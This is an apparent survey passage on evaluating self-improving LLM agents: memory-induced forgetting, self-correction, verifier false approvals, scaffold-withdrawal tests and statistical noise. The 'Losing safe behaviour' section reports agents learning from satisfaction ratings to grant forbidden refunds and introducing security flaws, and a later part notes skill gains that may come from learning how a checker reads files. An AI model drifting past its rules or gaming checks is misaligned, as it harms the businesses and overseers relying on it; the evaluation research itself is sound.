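A new lesson can also make the agent fail at tasks it used to solve. Tang and colleagues found that broad lessons did more of this damage than specific ones, and that the damage built up when each lesson was judged only by whether it improved performance on the task it came from. Testing new lessons on previously solved tasks cut the average loss on them from 5.2% to 1.3%.

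The overall score can hide this kind of forgetting. Over successive versions of MemPro on LoCoMo, about a third of the new questions changed between right and wrong at least once, even though every run ended 3 to 6 points above its starting version. Newly repaired questions were much more likely to fail at the next step than questions that had been correct all along. An evaluator should therefore keep a list of solved tasks and test each one more than once after every change to memory.

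Undoing such damage depends on a record of where each lesson came from. If the system records which lessons were in context during each run, an engineer who finds a faulty lesson can also find the runs it influenced and the later lessons the agent drew from them. The engineer can then remove all of these lessons, or at least retest the later ones.

### Losing safe behaviour

An agent can also lose safe behaviour as its memory grows, even if no one changes its weights. If a customer-service agent learns mainly from satisfaction ratings, it may store the lesson that refunds please customers and begin offering them when the rules forbid it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that models became less safe as they accumulated memories, and that agents introduced security flaws when they created and reused their own tools. Tang and colleagues' results also suggest that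 security is a weak point. On AgentDojo, which tests whether an agent can resist malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, lessons failed 19.8% of the tasks chosen to expose overgeneralisation, the highest rate among their 14 benchmarks. That figure measures faulty lessons, not willingness to carry out harmful requests, so a team should test refusals and permission limits separately. It should repeat those tests as memory grows, because a safety test with an empty memory is weak evidence of how the agent will behave after months of writing its own lessons.

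## Checking the agent's work without outside feedback

Deciding whether to store a lesson is one case where an agent without outside feedback has to judge its own work. The agent can use such judgements to change the model's weights, as with a self-reward, or just to choose which of several attempts to submit or whether to revise a draft.

### Self-correction since 2023

The simplest method is to ask the model to review its answer and try again, with no new information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that this usually lowered accuracy. After two rounds of review, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about common sense. Earlier papers had reported gains because they used the answer key to stop the review once an answer was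 right, so the model could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the answer key was used this way, but fell to 74.7% without it.

Training can change this. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, started with a Gemini model whose second attempt at competition maths problems was 11.2 points worse than its first. Fine-tuning on examples of corrections mostly taught it to leave its answers alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning had the same effect, because a model can earn the full reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. Their method, SCoRe, first trains the second attempt while holding the first close to the original model's. It then trains both attempts, with a bonus on the second of

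$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for the two attempts and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Fixing a wrong answer earns extra, and spoiling a right one costs extra. The trained model scored 60.0% on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second. It turned a right answer into a wrong one on 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%. SCoRe needs an answer key during training but not afterwards.

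Newer models without such training still vary widely. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, compared first and revised answers in 82 combinations of model and test, and revision lowered accuracy in 39 of them. If $a$ is the initial accuracy, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h.$$

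Llama-3.1-8B initially scored 17.4% on GSM8K. When it revised its answers, it corrected 35.0% of the wrong ones and made 19.1% of the right ones wrong, for a gain of 25.5 points. A model that started at 80% and had the same two rates would lose about 8 points. Revision can therefore stop helping as a model improves, even if the model reviews its work as well as before.

### When checking is easier than solving

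Self-correction works best when checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. In a SAT problem, the model has to set true-or-false variables so that every condition in a formula holds. Fifty variables have about $10^{15}$ possible settings, but checking one setting takes a single pass through the conditions. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found that a second look removed about two-thirds of the errors on such problems, averaged over five models. It changed right answers to wrong ones on at most 2.1% of the problems, compared with up to 13.25% on two benchmarks of difficult reasoning and expert knowledge.

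Checking an answer is no easier than producing it when both require the same knowledge or the same search. The repository agent can check that a timeout is set on a particular line by opening the file, but to check that nothing else overrides that timeout, it has to search the code again, and it may miss the same file twice. Answers are also hard to check when the task has no clear standard of correctness. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its score fell.

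### How false approvals limit selection

Suppose an agent keeps trying until a checker approves an attempt. Each attempt is right with probability $p$, and the checker approves right attempts with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. If the attempts are independent, the chance that an approved attempt is right is

$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Although more attempts make an approval more likely, they do not make it more trustworthy, because the number of attempts does not appear in the formula.

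*VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic values for $t$ and $f$. A model wrote programs to check file-management tasks, and the paper compares their verdicts with those of the benchmark's own verifier on 85 results from an agent using GLM-5.2. The programs approved 18 of the 19 correct results and 3 of the 66 wrong ones. The table applies those rates to tasks of different difficulty.

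| Chance that an attempt is right | 50% | 22% (as measured) | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an approved attempt is right | 95% | 86% | 52% | 17% |

A checker that approves fewer than one in 20 bad results is good enough for tasks the agent often completes, but on tasks the agent almost never completes, most of its approvals are mistakes. Those are also the tasks where many attempts are most needed, so reducing false approvals matters more there than adding attempts.

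### Verify by Doing

A checker that reads only the agent's own account of its work can easily approve a bad result. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify by Doing*, built one that inspects the result with tools. An Actor does the task and an Evaluator checks it. Both use the same model with fixed weights, but each has its own editable instructions, skills and list of checks. The method spends three rounds on each task:

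1. The agent attempts the task twice. In the first round, both attempts use the Actor's starting procedures. Later, one attempt uses the current procedures and the other uses a proposed revision.
2. The Evaluator opens files, reads spreadsheet cells or queries saved records, and notes which requirements the results meet, break or leave unresolved. If there is a proposed revision of the Evaluator, it inspects the same results separately.
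3. A reviewer with fixed instructions compares the two Evaluators' reports in both orders. The revised Evaluator replaces the current one only if it wins both times.
4. A selector, also with fixed instructions, uses the winning Evaluator's findings to choose the best output so far, which may come from an earlier round.
5. The revised Actor replaces the current one only if the selector chose its new output and clearly preferred that output in both of the required comparisons.
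6. An editor turns the findings into proposed revisions for the next round.

In one task, the agent had to send a press release to contacts listed in a spreadsheet. Both initial attempts failed to read the spreadsheet and sent nothing. The Evaluator retrieved the rows with a different operation, so the editor added that operation to the Actor's instructions and told the Evaluator to test any future claim that a file was unavailable. The next attempt sent the emails.

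Lin and colleagues tested the method on office workflows (AutomationBench), the banking tasks from τ³-Bench and professional documents (GDPval). The first two columns show the percentage of tasks passed, and the third shows the average score against a grading rubric.

| Method | AutomationBench | Banking | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3 | 35.1 | 70.8 |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by the initial Evaluator | 31.2 | 40.5 | 76.8 |
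| Strongest competing method without benchmark scores | 33.7 | 45.4 | 80.1 |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0 | 49.5 | 82.4 |
| Verify by Doing, no new inspections with tools | 34.3 | 46.0 | 80.5 |
| Verify by Doing, Evaluator never revised | 35.4 | 47.1 | 81.1 |
| A method guided by the benchmark's scores | 42.6 | 56.4 | 83.6 |

The gains over the strongest competitors are 3.3, 4.1 and 2.3 points. On all three benchmarks, removing the inspections lowered scores more than freezing the Evaluator did. Freezing it lowered scores by 1.3 to 2.4 points, about the standard deviation between runs, so the evidence for this effect is mainly that it appeared on all three benchmarks. The competing methods are also adapted versions. Two of them normally search a tree of possible changes, and a limit of six attempts allows little of that search.

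A higher score could come from better outputs or from better choices among the same outputs. To separate the two, Lin and colleagues gave different Evaluators the same six finished outputs for each AutomationBench task. The initial Evaluator's choices passed 31.2% of the time, and those of the Evaluator revised by Verify by Doing passed 35.8%, so better checking alone added 4.6 points. The full method beat best-of-six by 5.8 points, which suggests that most of its advantage comes from better choices. The comparison is rough because the full method chose from a different set of outputs.

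In one of these tasks, two attempts sent the same invoices and made the same updates, but one reply also listed the skipped sponsors, although the instructions said to report only completed actions. The initial Evaluator found no important difference, while the revised one checked the reply against the instructions and caught the violation.

The checks sometimes accept revisions that make the output worse. When Lin and colleagues later scored the Actor revisions that the software had accepted, 156 had improved the output and 45 had made it worse. In a finance task, tools accurately reported when a file was saved, but the Evaluator mistook that time for the date of the report. It put all six invoices in the wrong category, and the selector replaced a correct output with a wrong one.

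### A checking program for open-ended tasks

A story or a piece of advice has no saved records to inspect. *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UCoE, a method for such work. Its checker is a program that has a language model score a response on several criteria, then combines the scores.

To choose between candidate programs, UCoE tests them on pairs of responses. One is an ordinary response, and the other is a copy with a single fault added, such as a missing requirement, an unsupported claim or irrelevant material. The pairs form families by type of fault. If a program prefers the better response in family $j$ with probability $p_j$, UCoE picks the program with the highest value of

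$$\min_j\,(2p_j - 1).$$

Suppose one program is right 95%, 95% and 50% of the time on three families of faults, and another is right 75% of the time on each. The first has the higher average, but it does no better than chance on the third family. UCoE picks the second program because its weakest value is 0.5, while the first program's is 0.

During use, the program finds the weakest criterion in a draft, the agent makes one repair, and the program selects which version to return. Only accepted repairs can add to the agent's memory. From time to time, the software proposes new programs based on completed tasks. A new program must do better on its weakest family, win more held-out comparisons than it loses, and avoid large losses on any family.

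A judge model preferred an 8B model's responses with UCoE to its direct answers 59.0% of the time, and a 27B model's 57.2% of the time, where 50% means no difference. The judge for the 27B model was the larger model whose answers had helped to define the criteria during set-up, so it may have favoured responses like its own. The 8B result doesn't have this problem. On one benchmark, Arena-Hard, the preference fell from 58.3% to 50.8% without the repair step. It fell only to 56.7% when the starting program was chosen at random instead of by the weakest-family rule, so the repair step matters much more than the rule.

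Xu and colleagues also show why a better checker may change little. If $q$ is the probability that exactly one of two responses is adequate, and $s$ is the share of those cases in which the checker picks the adequate one, the checker improves on a random choice by $q\,(s - \tfrac{1}{2})$. With $q = 0.3$ and $s = 0.8$, the gain is 9 percentage points. A perfect checker would gain 15, and further progress would require better or more varied responses.

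### VeriEvolve and the benchmark's verifier

VeriEvolve writes its checking program before it improves the agent. A model uses the instruction and the starting files to create examples of correct, incorrect and nearly correct results, then writes a program that tells them apart. This program stays fixed while VeriEvolve searches for better ways to do the task. Out of 30 file-management tasks, GLM-5.2 completed 18, up from six, and Claude completed all 30, up from 27. The evaluation did not include a comparison with the same number of plain retries, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts.

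Three of GLM-5.2's approved results were wrong. In one case, the program checked only five of the eight empty folders that needed a placeholder file. VeriEvolve compared the faulty result with a correct one from Claude, found the missing files and added the other three folders to the check. It repaired all three programs this way.

The models never saw the benchmark's verifier, but Li and colleagues used it to decide which programs were accurate enough to use, which approvals were mistakes and which of Claude's results were safe to compare against. They also looked at replacing the verifier for identifying mistaken approvals by flagging any approved result that differed from Claude's. That would have caught all three mistakes but also flagged 10 of the 18 correct results.

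All of these methods keep some evidence or help from outside the agent.

| Method | Evidence it uses while working | Other outside help |
|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | None | An answer key during training |
| Verify by Doing | Files and saved records, read with tools | Tasks that the agent can safely repeat |
| UCoE | The request and the scores of a separate model | A larger model's answers at set-up, and test pairs with a known better side |
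| VeriEvolve | The final state of files or databases | The benchmark's verifier, and a stronger agent's results |

Verify by Doing comes closest to working without outside feedback, since it uses no labels or benchmark scores. It still depends on an environment that shows whether the work was done. It also makes six attempts and chooses the best, which an agent that sends real payments could not do.

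### Feedback friction

An accurate checker improves a revision only if the model acts on its feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten chances to correct each wrong answer. After each attempt, GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the right answer and sometimes a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. All the models improved, mostly in the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached if they had used all the sound feedback. On AIME 2024, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 points below that level.

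In 62.8% to 100% of the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got wrong, it had failed to use clear and accurate feedback. The figure varied with the benchmark and whether the model used extended thinking. Poor feedback explained most of the remaining errors. Neither the model's confidence nor its familiarity with the subject predicted which problems would stay unsolved. Making the model sample 25 answers and discard those it had already tried helped, but did not fully fix the problem. The models tested date from early 2025, and newer ones may use feedback better.

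*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) infers that a model that can't repair its reasoning when given the right answer is unlikely to self-correct without it.

Choosing between finished attempts avoids this problem because no model has to revise anything, which may be one reason selection accounts for so much of Verify by Doing's gain. A team that relies on revision should record separately how often the checker finds a real fault and how often the next attempt fixes it. If the checker finds most faults but the next attempt fixes few of them, a better checker will not help much, and the team should generate more varied attempts or train the model to use feedback.

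## Testing whether the agent improves without the scaffold

An agent that checks and revises its own work may do better on its current task without learning anything it can use on the next one. To find out whether an agent works and keeps improving without its scaffold, a team should first train agents with and without the scaffold and test each agent under both conditions. It should then freeze the agent, remove the scaffold and measure how much performance remains. Finally, it should let the agent work without outside feedback and check whether its scores on held-out tasks rise.

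### Training and testing with and without the support

Pairing each of the two kinds of training with each of the two kinds of test gives four conditions. All four use the same reward, tasks and number of training steps.

| | Tested with the support | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the support | $A$: performance under the usual conditions | $B$: performance after withdrawal |
| Trained without it | $C$: what the support does for a model that never practised with it | $D$: what ordinary practice achieves |

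$A$ alone says nothing about independence, and $B$ alone doesn't show that the support helped training. Two comparisons do most of the work:

$$\text{lasting benefit} = B - D, \qquad \text{dependence created by training} = (A - B) - (C - D).$$

The dependence gap of the agent trained with the support is $A - B$. This gap may be large simply because the support would help any model, so the second formula subtracts the same gap for the model trained without the support. Testing the untrained model with and without the support also shows whether the gap existed before training.

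*SKILL0* reports $A$ as 86.3, $B$ as 87.9 and $D$ as 78.9 on ALFWorld, but does not report $C$. The lasting benefit, $B - D$, is therefore 9 points.

An agent's scores with and without the support can happen to match in a single test. Lin and colleagues got better evidence by tracking both scores throughout SkillC's training. The gap typically closed by step 100 to 120, and the scores stayed close until training ended at step 180.

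### Whether an action list prevents transfer

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. One of the five was BabyAI, a simulated grid world with short tasks such as picking up a key, and only BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step. Training a 7B model in BabyAI lowered its score on WebShop from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model had come to depend on the list, but they did not train a model without the list.

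In an experiment, Stanford students trained a 3B model on BabyAI twice, once with the list at every step and once with only a few fixed examples of the action format. They then tested both versions with and without the list, and also on ALFWorld.

| 3B model | BabyAI with the list | BabyAI without it | Loss on removal | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.273 | 0.188 | 0.085 | 0.013 |
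| Trained with the list | 0.321 | 0.273 | 0.048 | 0.013 |
| Trained without the list | 0.323 | 0.281 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

Training created a dependence of 0.006 (0.048 − 0.042), which is negligible. Adding a BabyAI-style list to ALFWorld did not help either. In one ALFWorld run, the agent had to heat an apple but found none in the fridge, so it picked up a potato and got stuck trying to heat and cool it. The students concluded that BabyAI had taught the model to act on the nearest plausible object, and that transfer failed because the training tasks were narrow, not because of the interface.

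The design is right, but the test is weak. Training raised the BabyAI score by only 5 points, compared with 24.7 for the same base model in Xi and colleagues' study, so the model had less opportunity to become dependent on anything. The set-ups evidently differ, since the untrained model scored 61.83 in one and 27.3 in the other. The ALFWorld score of 0.013 is one success in 80 games, so it could hardly fall any further. In Xi and colleagues' study, BabyAI training cut the 3B model's ALFWorld score from 13.19 to 4.50, a drop that the students' test could not have detected. The students also trained each version only once.

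Xi and colleagues' own results give a better reason to doubt their explanation. The 3B model trained with the same list, and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. The 7B model gained an average of 1.8 points across the three environments other than WebShop. If the list generally made agents dependent, the harm should have been more widespread.

The evidence that narrow training tasks caused the collapse is not much stronger, since the students never trained a model on a broader mix. Xi and colleagues trained a 7B model only on TextCraft, a crafting game, and it gained 6.65 points on average in the other environments, so training in a single environment does not always prevent transfer. The missing experiment is to train the 7B model on BabyAI with and without the list, then test both versions on WebShop, where the collapse occurred.

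### Removing the support from a frozen agent

To measure how much performance the agent keeps without the scaffold, the team holds the weights, notes and tools constant and stops the agent from writing to memory. It then runs the same tasks with and without the scaffold. Before looking at the results, the team should decide how large a loss it would accept.

A skill that is turned off but not removed may still affect the agent. Many agents first see only the names and descriptions of their skills, and open a skill's full text when they choose it. *Agent Skills Matter* (Geng, He and colleagues, 2026) has a "skill-disabled" condition in which the skill stays installed and the prompt tells the agent not to use any skills. The agent may still see the description, and the added instruction could change its behaviour. For a withdrawal test, the team should delete the skill and check the recorded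 runs for signs that the agent still reached it.

Deleting a skill also shortens the prompt, and prompt length can affect the score regardless of content. Replacing the skill with irrelevant text of equal length, as a placebo, controls for this. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on programming and data tasks with no skills, with three skills found by keyword search, and with three irrelevant skills of similar length. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the largest test, solved 87% of 1,979 tasks without skills, 83% with the retrieved ones and 84% with the irrelevant ones. Because the irrelevant skills lowered the score almost as much as the retrieved ones, most of the loss seems to come from the extra text rather than from bad advice in the retrieved skills.

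The same control can also show that a skill's content matters. Sha and colleagues wrote 18 tasks that required specific values, such as the dose of a reagent, which the models could find only in a particular research skill. All four models scored zero with no skill, with the placebo and with keyword search, which failed to find the right skill. When given the right skill, they solved 61% to 78% of the tasks. The models answered in a single reply, so these tests measure the effect of adding a skill to a prompt, not how an agent uses it over many steps.

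### Measuring improvement without outside feedback

In the last step, the agent resumes work and may update itself, but it receives no outside feedback. At set intervals, the team copies the agent, tests the copy on held-out tasks and then deletes it, so that nothing from the test enters the agent's memory. The scores must not influence which version the team keeps or when it stops, because that would be outside feedback too.

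Two other copies of the agent should run alongside the one being tested. A frozen copy shows whether the test itself has drifted, and a copy that still gets outside feedback shows whether removing that feedback caused any plateau.

The agent's own record of progress cannot replace the held-out test. In *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), agents revised themselves over several rounds and kept the versions that scored best on validation tasks. Those scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but independent rescoring of the same versions showed anything from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. The agents' individual choices between versions were no better than chance, so they had mostly been keeping versions that had scored well by luck.

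### Retries with the same compute

A test should compare an agent that improves itself over many runs with one that uses the same amount of computation on extra attempts. Otherwise, the first agent's gain could come from computation alone.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared revised harnesses with the originals on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. In one condition, the agents had no outside feedback and revised their own harness by reading their past runs. The average score across three models went from 68.2% with the original harness to 67.4% with the revised one. When the models instead made five separate attempts with the original harness and picked the best, the average was 72.3%. The worst result from self-revision was for GPT-5.4, which fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Each score averages only two runs, so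 the smaller differences may be noise, but the average shows no sign of improvement.

Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, on skills that GPT-5.5 had revised over up to ten rounds. In parallel sampling, the model attempts each task several times with the original skill, and the task counts as solved if any attempt is right. In sequential refinement, the model sees its previous answer and tries again, and only the last answer counts.

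| Benchmark | Original skill | Evolved skill | Parallel sampling | Sequential refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (questions on web snippets) | 75.64 | 77.93 | 77.50 | 75.79 |
| OfficeQA (questions on Treasury documents) | 62.84 | 69.59 | 69.59 | 62.16 |
| LiveMath (questions on recent maths papers) | 49.06 | 42.45 | 68.87 | 48.11 |
| SpreadsheetBench (editing workbooks) | 50.53 | 85.77 | 54.80 | 45.20 |

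On SearchQA, parallel sampling scores 0.43 points below the evolved skill, a difference of six questions out of 1,400. On SpreadsheetBench, it scores 30.96 points below. Parallel sampling's score is an upper bound, because a real agent would have to recognise which of its answers was right. The tie on OfficeQA therefore doesn't prove that retries would work as well as the skill in practice, but the large lead on SpreadsheetBench is strong evidence that the skill added something.

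The SpreadsheetBench skill tells the agent to calculate values in Python, save the workbook, reopen it and check the target cells. The original agent often wrote formulas, which the benchmark's checker read as empty cells. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning how the checker reads a file.

Progress in the study was also irregular. Across three models and five benchmarks, only 55 of 388 proposed revisions set a new best validation score. Most of those 55 came in the first four rounds, but six of the 11 revised skills that Liu and colleagues selected first appeared in rounds 6 to 9. A short plateau is therefore weak evidence that improvement has ended.

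All 11 selected skills came from runs in which the model saw failed attempts. When it saw only successes, it sometimes generalised from coincidences. In one case, DeepSeek V4-Pro studied eight successes and changed the required answer from an option's letter to its full text, which cut the validation score from 40.0 to 11.4. The benchmark verifier's labels on the attempts and the validation scores provided outside feedback throughout. The study therefore shows that skills can improve with outside feedback, but it does not show that an agent can improve them on its own.

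### Rules that the feedback does not state

An agent can score higher on held-out tasks by memorising corrections if those tasks resemble the practice tasks. CLR-Bench, from *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses hidden rules to test for this. In one task, the agent writes a program that counts flight segments, excluding those "in review queue B8". The agent isn't told that the queue stands for the founding members of Star Alliance, only that Lufthansa is an example. Practice feedback then reveals that Thai Airways belongs to the queue and ITA Airways does not. The test includes founding members that never appeared in the feedback, such as United Airlines, and similar airlines that do not belong.

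An agent can pass practice by listing the airlines it has been told about, without learning the underlying rule. In the ACE method, the agent keeps a playbook of lessons. With GPT-6-Luna, ACE passed 95% of the practice levels but got only 8% of the test cases with unseen members right. A control that kept the raw practice history in the prompt got 13%, so rewriting the feedback as lessons had not helped the agent to generalise. With the stronger GPT-6-Sol, ACE and a similar method solved 59% to 60% of these cases, against 49% for the raw history. Whether a method learns rules or only stores exceptions can therefore depend on the model.

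One experiment withdrew a hint while learning continued. The hint said that each label stands for a well-known named group, and the agent received it only at the first of four levels, each of which adds a new rule. With ACE and GPT-6-Luna, the results at the later levels were:

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint at any level | 64% | 44% | 23% |
| Hint at level 1 only | 75% | 58% | 39% |

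The benefit continued after the researchers removed the hint from the instructions, but the agent could have copied the hint into its playbook and so still had it. Deleting any copy from the playbook before level 2 would show whether the agent still needed the text. The agent also received practice feedback at every level, so this result does not show that it improves without outside feedback.

### Memory resets and new environments

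Clearing the memory at the end of the learning period shows whether the improvement was in the notes or somewhere else, such as the weights.

Turning memory off throughout a run instead measures how much memory contributes to learning. Wang and colleagues did this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the agent must discover, allowing 2,000 actions in each condition. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 without memory, 59.3 when it could write memories and 77.5 when it could also write skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 in the same conditions. These agents clearly improved during a game, but the games gave them detailed feedback, and each agent adapted its harness to a single game.

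Testing agents on new tasks and in new environments helps show whether an improvement is more general. Wang and colleagues also let agents revise their harness on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, with the benchmark's own tests as feedback, and used 10 others to select a version. On the remaining 34, the average score was 63.2% both before and after the revisions. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5's spreadsheet skill raised success by 53.3 points on edits to individual cells in new workbooks, but by only 2.9 points on changes to whole sheets.

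A team should also test the agent with and without the support in each new environment. The banking test of the annealed model did not include this comparison.

### How much of a difference is noise

The simplest control is to score an unchanged agent more than once. In Liu and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same skill scored from 71.4% to 83.7% over eight evaluations on 49 questions. DeepSeek V4-Pro's evolved skill seemed to raise its LiveMath test score from 10.4% to 20.8%, but a second run with the original skill scored 23.6%. GPT-5.5's evolved skill had seemed 2.3 points better than the original on SearchQA, but it was 1.7 points worse when Liu and colleagues tested both skills three times on a smaller set of questions.

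The number of tasks an agent completes can stay stable across runs even when the results on individual tasks vary a lot. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports three runs of an unchanged harness that completed 30, 30 and 31 of 51 tasks, although 20 of the tasks changed outcome at least once.

For a success rate $p$ on $n$ independent tasks, the approximate 95% interval is

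$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 74% success on 128 tasks, this is 7.6 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 82%. To detect a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$ four times in five (80% power), each condition needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent episodes. For a rise from 65% to 70%, that is about 1,400. Running 140 tasks ten times each doesn't count as 1,400 independent episodes, because attempts at the same task tend to have similar outcomes.

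Comparing the two conditions task by task needs fewer episodes. If $d$ is the share of tasks whose outcome differs between the conditions, detecting a change of $\Delta$ takes about $7.84\,d/\Delta^2$ pairs. In the robot study, about 26% of tasks changed outcome between identical runs. At that rate, detecting a 5-point change would take about 815 pairs. Running the study's 33 evaluator tasks once in each condition could reveal only a change of about 25 points or more.

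Agents that learn as they work add another source of variation, because an early accident affects everything they store later. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) found that memory-based methods increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons, and by more than half in 11 of them. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, the standard deviation between runs reached about 2 to 5 points by the final round. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a team would need about 16 complete learning runs per condition to detect a 5-point gain, however many test tasks it used. For agents that do not learn, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 1-point gain takes eight runs of each agent if the benchmark score varies by 0.7 points between runs.

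### An invented example

Suppose a team trains the repository agent with a search skill and then wants to remove the skill. The numbers here are invented. The test has 1,400 held-out questions, and the team decides before testing to accept a loss of up to 5 points.

| | Tested with the skill | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the skill | 70% | 68% |
| Trained without it | 66% | 61% |

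The first agent scores 2 points lower once the skill is removed. Of the 1,400 questions, 154 go from right to wrong and 126 from wrong to right, which gives a 95% interval from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 0.3. This interval is within the 5-point limit, so the agent has retained its performance. It also scores 7 points higher than the agent trained without the skill, with an interval of about ±3.5 points. The team would have to repeat the training to attribute that lead to the skill, since it may be due to chance variation between the two training runs.

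The team then gives the agent 2,800 unlabelled questions about 50 repositories and lets it write notes without outside feedback. The held-out questions cover different parts of the same repositories. The agent's score rises from 68% to 71.5%, 74% and finally 75%. The team repeats the whole learning period four times, and the final scores range from 74.1% to 75.7%. The average scores at the end are:

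| Condition | Score | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with its own notes | 75.0% | – |
| Frozen agent, scored again | 67.9% | The test has become easier |
| Frozen agent, three attempts per question, choosing its own answer | 70.0% | More computation |
| Frozen agent with irrelevant notes of the same length | 67.2% | More text in the prompt |
| Agent with its notes deleted | 68.3% | A change outside the notes |
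| Agent with its notes, on new repositories | 66.4% | (Frozen agent on the same questions: 66.0%) |

The retry control is fair because its two extra attempts at each of the 1,400 test questions equal the 2,800 practice runs. The agent with notes scores 5 points higher than the control, with a sampling error of about 3.3 points either way from the choice of questions. A copy that kept its outside feedback reached 79%, so removing the feedback slowed the improvement but did not stop it.

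The team can conclude that the agent kept its performance to within 5 points without the skill and continued to improve without outside feedback. But the gain disappears when the notes are removed and does not carry over to new repositories, so the team cannot conclude that the agent became better at investigating code. It mainly learned facts about the 50 repositories it had worked on.

### What each result allows one to say

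| Result | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| High score with the support, much lower without it | The agent depends on the support | That training created the dependence, without the other cells |
| Equal scores with and without the support, before and after training | The support makes no measurable difference on these tasks | That the agent internalised it |
| After withdrawal, the agent beats one trained without the support, over several training runs | Training with the support left a lasting benefit | That the agent will keep improving |
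| Irrelevant text changes the score as much as the real text | The length of the prompt may explain the effect | That the content helped or harmed |
| Performance holds after withdrawal, then stays level | Retained performance, with no improvement large enough to detect | That withdrawal caused the plateau, unless a copy with feedback kept improving |
| The agent's own scores rise, but held-out scores do not | The agent got better at satisfying its own signal, or kept lucky versions | Continued improvement |
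| Held-out scores rise, but retries with the same compute do as well | Extra computation helps | That learning was worth more than retrying |
| Held-out scores rise without outside feedback and beat retries, over several learning runs | Continued improvement on this kind of task | Improvement in other environments |
| The gain disappears when the memory is cleared | The agent stored its improvement in text | That the model itself improved |
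| The gain appears only in familiar environments | The agent learned about those environments | That it became better at learning or investigating |
| The difference is no larger than the variation between repeated runs | The test detected no change | That there was no change |
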